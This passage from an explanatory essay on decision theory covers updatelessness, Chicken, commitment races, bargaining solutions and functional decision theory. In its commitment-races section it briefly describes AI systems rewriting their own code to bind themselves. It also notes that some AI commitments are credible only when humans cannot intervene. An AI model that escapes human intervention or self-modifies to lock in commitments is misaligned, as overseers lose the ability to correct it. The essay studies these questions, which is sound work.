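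She can avoid circular reasoning by basing her policy on g, her probability before he moved that he looks. Always daring is worth 3g, since she gets 3 if he looks and 0 if he doesn't. Giving way when he dares is worth 1 whether or not he looks, so she should always dare if g is above one third.

### Judging from the choice not to look

One way to repair the rule is to judge Alice's policy from the moment Carl chose not to look. As in counterfactual mugging, the answer can depend on which moment we judge from. If Carl refused to look because he expected Alice to swerve for people who refuse, his refusal was a response to her policy, and she should set it aside too. If her policy is to swerve for people who refuse, he refuses and she gets 1. If her policy is to dare against them, he gets 0 by refusing and 1 by looking, so he looks and she gets 3.

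But if Carl decides not to look before thinking about how Alice treats people who don't look, he couldn't have taken that part of her policy into account either, so she is back to swerving. She could judge from the moment when he decided not to think about it, but he might also have made that decision without thinking about her, and so on indefinitely.

The regress ends if Carl's ignorance never depended on how people respond to it. A car with jammed steering will keep going whatever Alice's policy is, so she should swerve for it. But if Carl habitually dares without looking because people give way, or because someone taught him to for that reason, his behavior does depend on how people like Alice respond.

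If Alice looks for links, she doesn't have to search for the right moment. She only needs to ask whether Carl would still have refused to look if her policy had been to dare. She probably can't be sure, so let d be the probability she gave beforehand that he would have looked in that case. Daring against people who refuse is worth 3d and swerving is worth 1, so she should dare if d is above one third. If a crash left her with -10 instead of 0, d would have to be above about 85%.

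This repair leaves Alice relying on a judgement about Carl, and he has to make a similar judgement about her. He might consider it a threat that she dares against people who won't look, and his own policy might be to dare against anyone who makes threats.

### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this kind of contest in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Such agents gain by committing before they learn what others have committed to, so they may commit too early, when they know little. Becoming updateless is one way to win the race, since it is like making many commitments at once.

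Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that go to war when they meet because each has resolved to punish bullying but they define it differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

The two solutions can differ a lot. Suppose a rice farm and an orchard have to divide 100 units of water, and the orchard can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the rice farm about 67 and the orchard about 33. If the rice farm has committed to fighting for 67 and the orchard for 50, their demands add up to 117 units, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

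Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is big, but he worries that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code before it was wise enough to choose well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that some commitments may be credible only if humans can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents.

Parfit illustrates the danger of threats in *Reasons and Persons* with two people who share an island. One always carries out threats, has a bomb that could destroy the island, and uses threats to enslave the other. The slave can escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since nobody gains by threatening such a person. But if the bomb's owner forgets about the change and makes another threat, this time over a coconut, the former slave ignores it and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat.

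### Making bullying unprofitable

Yudkowsky replies to Kokotajlo that these races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. His example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. If someone demanded $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would get slightly less than $5 on average. The other player can't change this by committing to the demand earlier.

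Alice could treat Carl in the same way if she thinks that both of them should swerve. When he dares without looking, she swerves with a probability slightly below two thirds. He then gets slightly less on average than the 2 he would have got by agreeing that both should swerve. She gets about 0.67 on average, instead of the 1 she would have got by always swerving, but he no longer gains by not looking.

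This method also makes disagreements about fairness less disastrous. If the rice farm demands 67 units and the orchard accepts with a probability just below 75%, the rice farm gets just under 50 on average and the deal fails about a quarter of the time. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could escape the other side's influence by not simulating it until after committing. After a potentially fatal flaw turned up in that argument, the post fell back on a similar point, the hope that a small overlap between the two sides' demands would not escalate to disaster.

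Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that there is a good solution, even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Another commenter pointed out that Carl could use Alice's method on her, by finding out what she considers fair and punishing her according to how far it is from what he considers fair. Either player's method works if the other player adjusts to it.

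Agreeing to cooperate if the other side does won't settle the matter. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that such conditional commitments work in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players can agree on which outcome to aim for. In bargaining problems like Chicken, they may not agree. Alice wants to dare while Carl swerves, Carl wants the reverse, and if both swerve, neither gets their first choice.

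### Possibilities nobody had thought of

So far, Alice has given some probability to everything Carl might do. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, deals with agents that haven't thought of some possibilities. In its main example, Alice plays another game of Chicken, moving second against a predictor who foresees her policy. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

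At first, Alice knows only of "normal" predictors, who make their best move against her policy. She plans to dare no matter what happens, and expects the predictor to swerve. When the predictor dares instead, it occurs to her that there could be "crazy" predictors, who dare whatever her policy is. She can't learn this by ordinary updating, because her prior assigned them no probability.

A closed-minded updateless agent would stick to its original prior and crash. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of crazy predictors. If that prior gives crazy predictors probability p, always daring is worth −10p and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if p is above 10%. With the payoffs in the game against Carl, p would have to be above two thirds for swerving to be better.

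She doesn't update on having seen the predictor dare. If she did, she would be sure the predictor was crazy, since a normal one would have swerved in response to her plan, and she would swerve no matter how small p was. An open-minded agent adds the new possibility to its prior but still chooses its policy using the revised prior.

If p is above 10%, a normal predictor can exploit this by daring, which makes Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. The proposal allows this on the grounds that an Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the start would also have swerved, and that swerving is better than sticking to a plan that is bad by her own improved prior. Kokotajlo objected that the race would carry on, with agents now competing to do crazy things so that others revise their priors and give in. The reply in defense of the proposal was that others can gain only by making you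 aware of things you would have wanted to know anyway.

The counterparty rule needs a similar distinction between learning that something is possible and learning that it is true. Read strictly, it has you ignore any possibility that the counterparty never thought of. Suppose the driver in the desert, whose trip costs $995, has never considered that you might fall ill in the city. He would take you even if your policy was to pay unless ill, because the exception means nothing to him. That policy is worth $999,000 to you, while always paying is worth $994,000. If you ignore illness because he did, you give up $5,000 on average for nothing. (He loses $5 on average, so you might still think it wrong to take advantage of him.)

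You should therefore use your own prior, including every possibility you can now think of, and treat the counterparty's limited imagination as one of the causes of its response. If Carl has never thought about what Alice might do, she can do the same, without having to forget that he might be someone who would dare regardless.

### Learning and bargaining power

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that letting your action depend on what you learn about the other side involves a fundamental trade-off. You can respond well to them, but they can also use this to steer you. In Chicken, if Alice always does the opposite of Carl, she never crashes, but if Carl knows this, he will always dare. If Alice always dares, Carl can't steer her, but she crashes if he does the same.

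Reasoning about Carl can affect Alice in the same way as observing him. If she works out from his incentives that he will probably dare, she may already be inclined to give way, so she has a reason to commit herself before she thinks about him. Soto adds that she can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, Carl can influence it, and if it doesn't, she isn't using the information.

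An agent that stakes everything on its prior also takes large risks. If Alice thinks there is a 40% chance that Carl will look, she expects to average 1.2 by always daring, more than the 1 she gets by giving way. But if she is right about the odds, she will crash in 60% of games. Soto suggests that agents who update might survive longer, as cautious gamblers outlast those who bet everything on the best average return. But agents who update might also lose most of their resources to exploiters.

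As described earlier, Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updateless agents never need to stay ignorant unless another agent punishes them just for knowing something. He thinks an agent that does this should lose by it. Soto answered that updateless agents still have to choose beforehand what to react to.

Another commenter proposed treating the choice of a decision theory as a move in the game. Alice and Carl would each write a program to play for them. The programs first try to agree on a plan that is good for both players, and each carries out its part if it is confident that the other will too. If they can't agree, Alice's program limits Carl's average payoff to slightly less than he would get under the plan she considers best. The closer he comes to that plan, the more her program lets him have. Carl then gains by making his program cooperative and easy to understand, and it does him no good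 to commit to daring. Alice can safely learn that he has made that commitment, because it doesn't force her to swerve.

Soto replied that this depends on what the agents believe at the start. If they are confident enough that others will join the plan, they will look into it and carry it out. But an agent that expects to lose bargaining power by thinking about others may commit before it considers the plan. Carl might also have his own idea of a good plan and punish Alice for having a different one. Greater intelligence might not help, because agents that are better at cooperating may also be better at tricking each other. Soto compared this to trying to beat a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve.

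The commenter's proposal gives Alice a good policy if enough of the people she meets are like a Carl who adjusts to her, but Soto is right that she can't establish this by reasoning about the game alone. The counterparty rule doesn't solve this problem either, because to know whether a counterparty's ignorance should count, she needs to know how likely it is that the counterparty would have behaved differently if her policy had been different.

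### Copies in different roles

The counterparty rule can also fail when the counterparty knows everything the agent knows. The post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (FDT is functional decision theory) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. One, chosen at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns who has which role before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Their payoffs are below. The average is what a policy is worth to an agent that doesn't yet know its role.

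| Policy | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in either role | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Defect only as the guard | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Defect only as the inmate | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Defect in either role | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the standard formula for functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output for the observations it has made. The guard and the inmate have made different observations, so each treats the other's choice as fixed. Defecting is better whatever the other does, so both defect. An agent that knew it would play this game would rather commit to cooperating in either role, so the post argues that functional decision theory doesn't endorse itself.

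A commenter replied that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, covering every observation it might make. The post's author agreed that this solves the problem. Dai made the same change to his first version of updateless decision theory.

Choosing a policy is enough only if the agent also sets aside its role. A guard who takes its role into account will prefer the policy of defecting only as the guard, which would get it 6, and an inmate who does the same will prefer the policy of defecting only as the inmate, which would get it 5. Each then follows the policy it prefers, so both defect. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that choosing a policy while conditioning on observations doesn't have the desired effect, and for this reason prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

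Under the counterparty rule, each copy would take its role into account because the other copy knows it too, so both would defect. But what the guard gets depends on what the same agent would do as the inmate, so the two situations are linked. An agent that looks for such links chooses for both roles together and cooperates.
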